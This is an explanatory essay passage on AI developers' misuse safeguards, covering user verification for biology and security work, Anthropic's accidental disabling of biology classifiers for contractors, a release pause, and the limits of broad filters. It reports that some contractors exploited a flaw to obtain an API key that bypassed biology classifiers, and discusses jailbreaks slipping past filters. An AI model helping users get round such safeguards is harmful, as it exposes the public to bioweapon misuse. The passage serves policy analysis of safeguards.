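If a biologist and an attacker can send identical requests, a developer needs information from outside the conversation to tell them apart. Anthropic makes this argument about security testing, where whether a break-in is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission. It blocked such work on Fable 5 for this reason.

Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers' restrictions on model output before Fable 5, when it set out its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life sciences professionals access to versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive rules for biology. Anthropic gave trusted security partners access to Mythos 5 on a similar basis.

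Verifying users helps a developer estimate how likely they are to be malicious before they send a request. If malicious users are much rarer among verified biologists than among the public, the developer can accept a request from one of those biologists that it would block from a stranger. Verification also makes misuse riskier for the user, because the developer knows whom to report.

Some of the most detailed evidence on relaxed safeguards comes from an accident at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic concluded that someone planning an attack could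 probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the normal review never covered these conversations.

Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is weak evidence that people with unfiltered access rarely abuse it, since the search could have missed someone who used careful wording. Vetting is still a concern. These contractors had not gone through a program for verified scientists, but such a program also depends on somebody checking applications properly and keeping records afterwards.

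The same report describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the string of characters that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Someone who takes over a verified account gets the owner's privileges and good reputation, so a developer still has to watch for behavior that doesn't fit the owner.

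Real credentials don't prove a user's purpose either. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. That wording doesn't establish that a weapons program existed. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all but one of which involved models below the Fable and Mythos class. A government with a weapons program could supply its scientists with genuine degrees, laboratories and letters of reference, so verification probably works better against lone amateurs than against states.

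Verification also puts honest users' privacy at risk. A company that checks identities will have records linking named scientists to questions about pathogens, and those records could leak or attract a government's interest. Guillaud raises the prospect of restrictions tailored to each user's presumed intentions, which would require even more personal data.

Checks that rely on an employer or institution favor people who have one. A university virologist can prove an affiliation in minutes, but a student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small institute abroad may not be able to. Moussouris made a similar complaint about Mythos 5. A developer could accept other evidence, such as published work or a sponsor's recommendation, but each additional kind takes effort to check and gives impostors another way in.

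Despite these problems, verification can narrow the gap left by intent checks and classifiers. It makes the most sense for a small number of dangerous tasks, with monitoring that continues after the user passes the check. Requiring identification for help with ordinary chemistry homework would cause the same problems for little benefit.

### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened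 its monitoring.

The release pause, whose length depends on the classifiers, is separate from another delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic had faced much the same choice with Fable 5 and decided the other way, releasing the model with very broad filters and refining them later. A broad filter can make up for poor judgment by blocking an entire subject, but users then lose much of what they wanted the model for. It also can't make up for a jailbreak that gets past it altogether. The damage from such a jailbreak grows with the model's abilities, so a classifier that misses the same share of attacks as before can become inadequate.

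In his statement, Amodei didn't say whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless requests or both. He also didn't specify the standard they have to meet, so when the pause ends, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether the classifiers have met it. Waiting has a commercial cost for Anthropic, which makes the concern more credible. The pause covers only Anthropic's models, so competitors can still release theirs with whatever filters they have.
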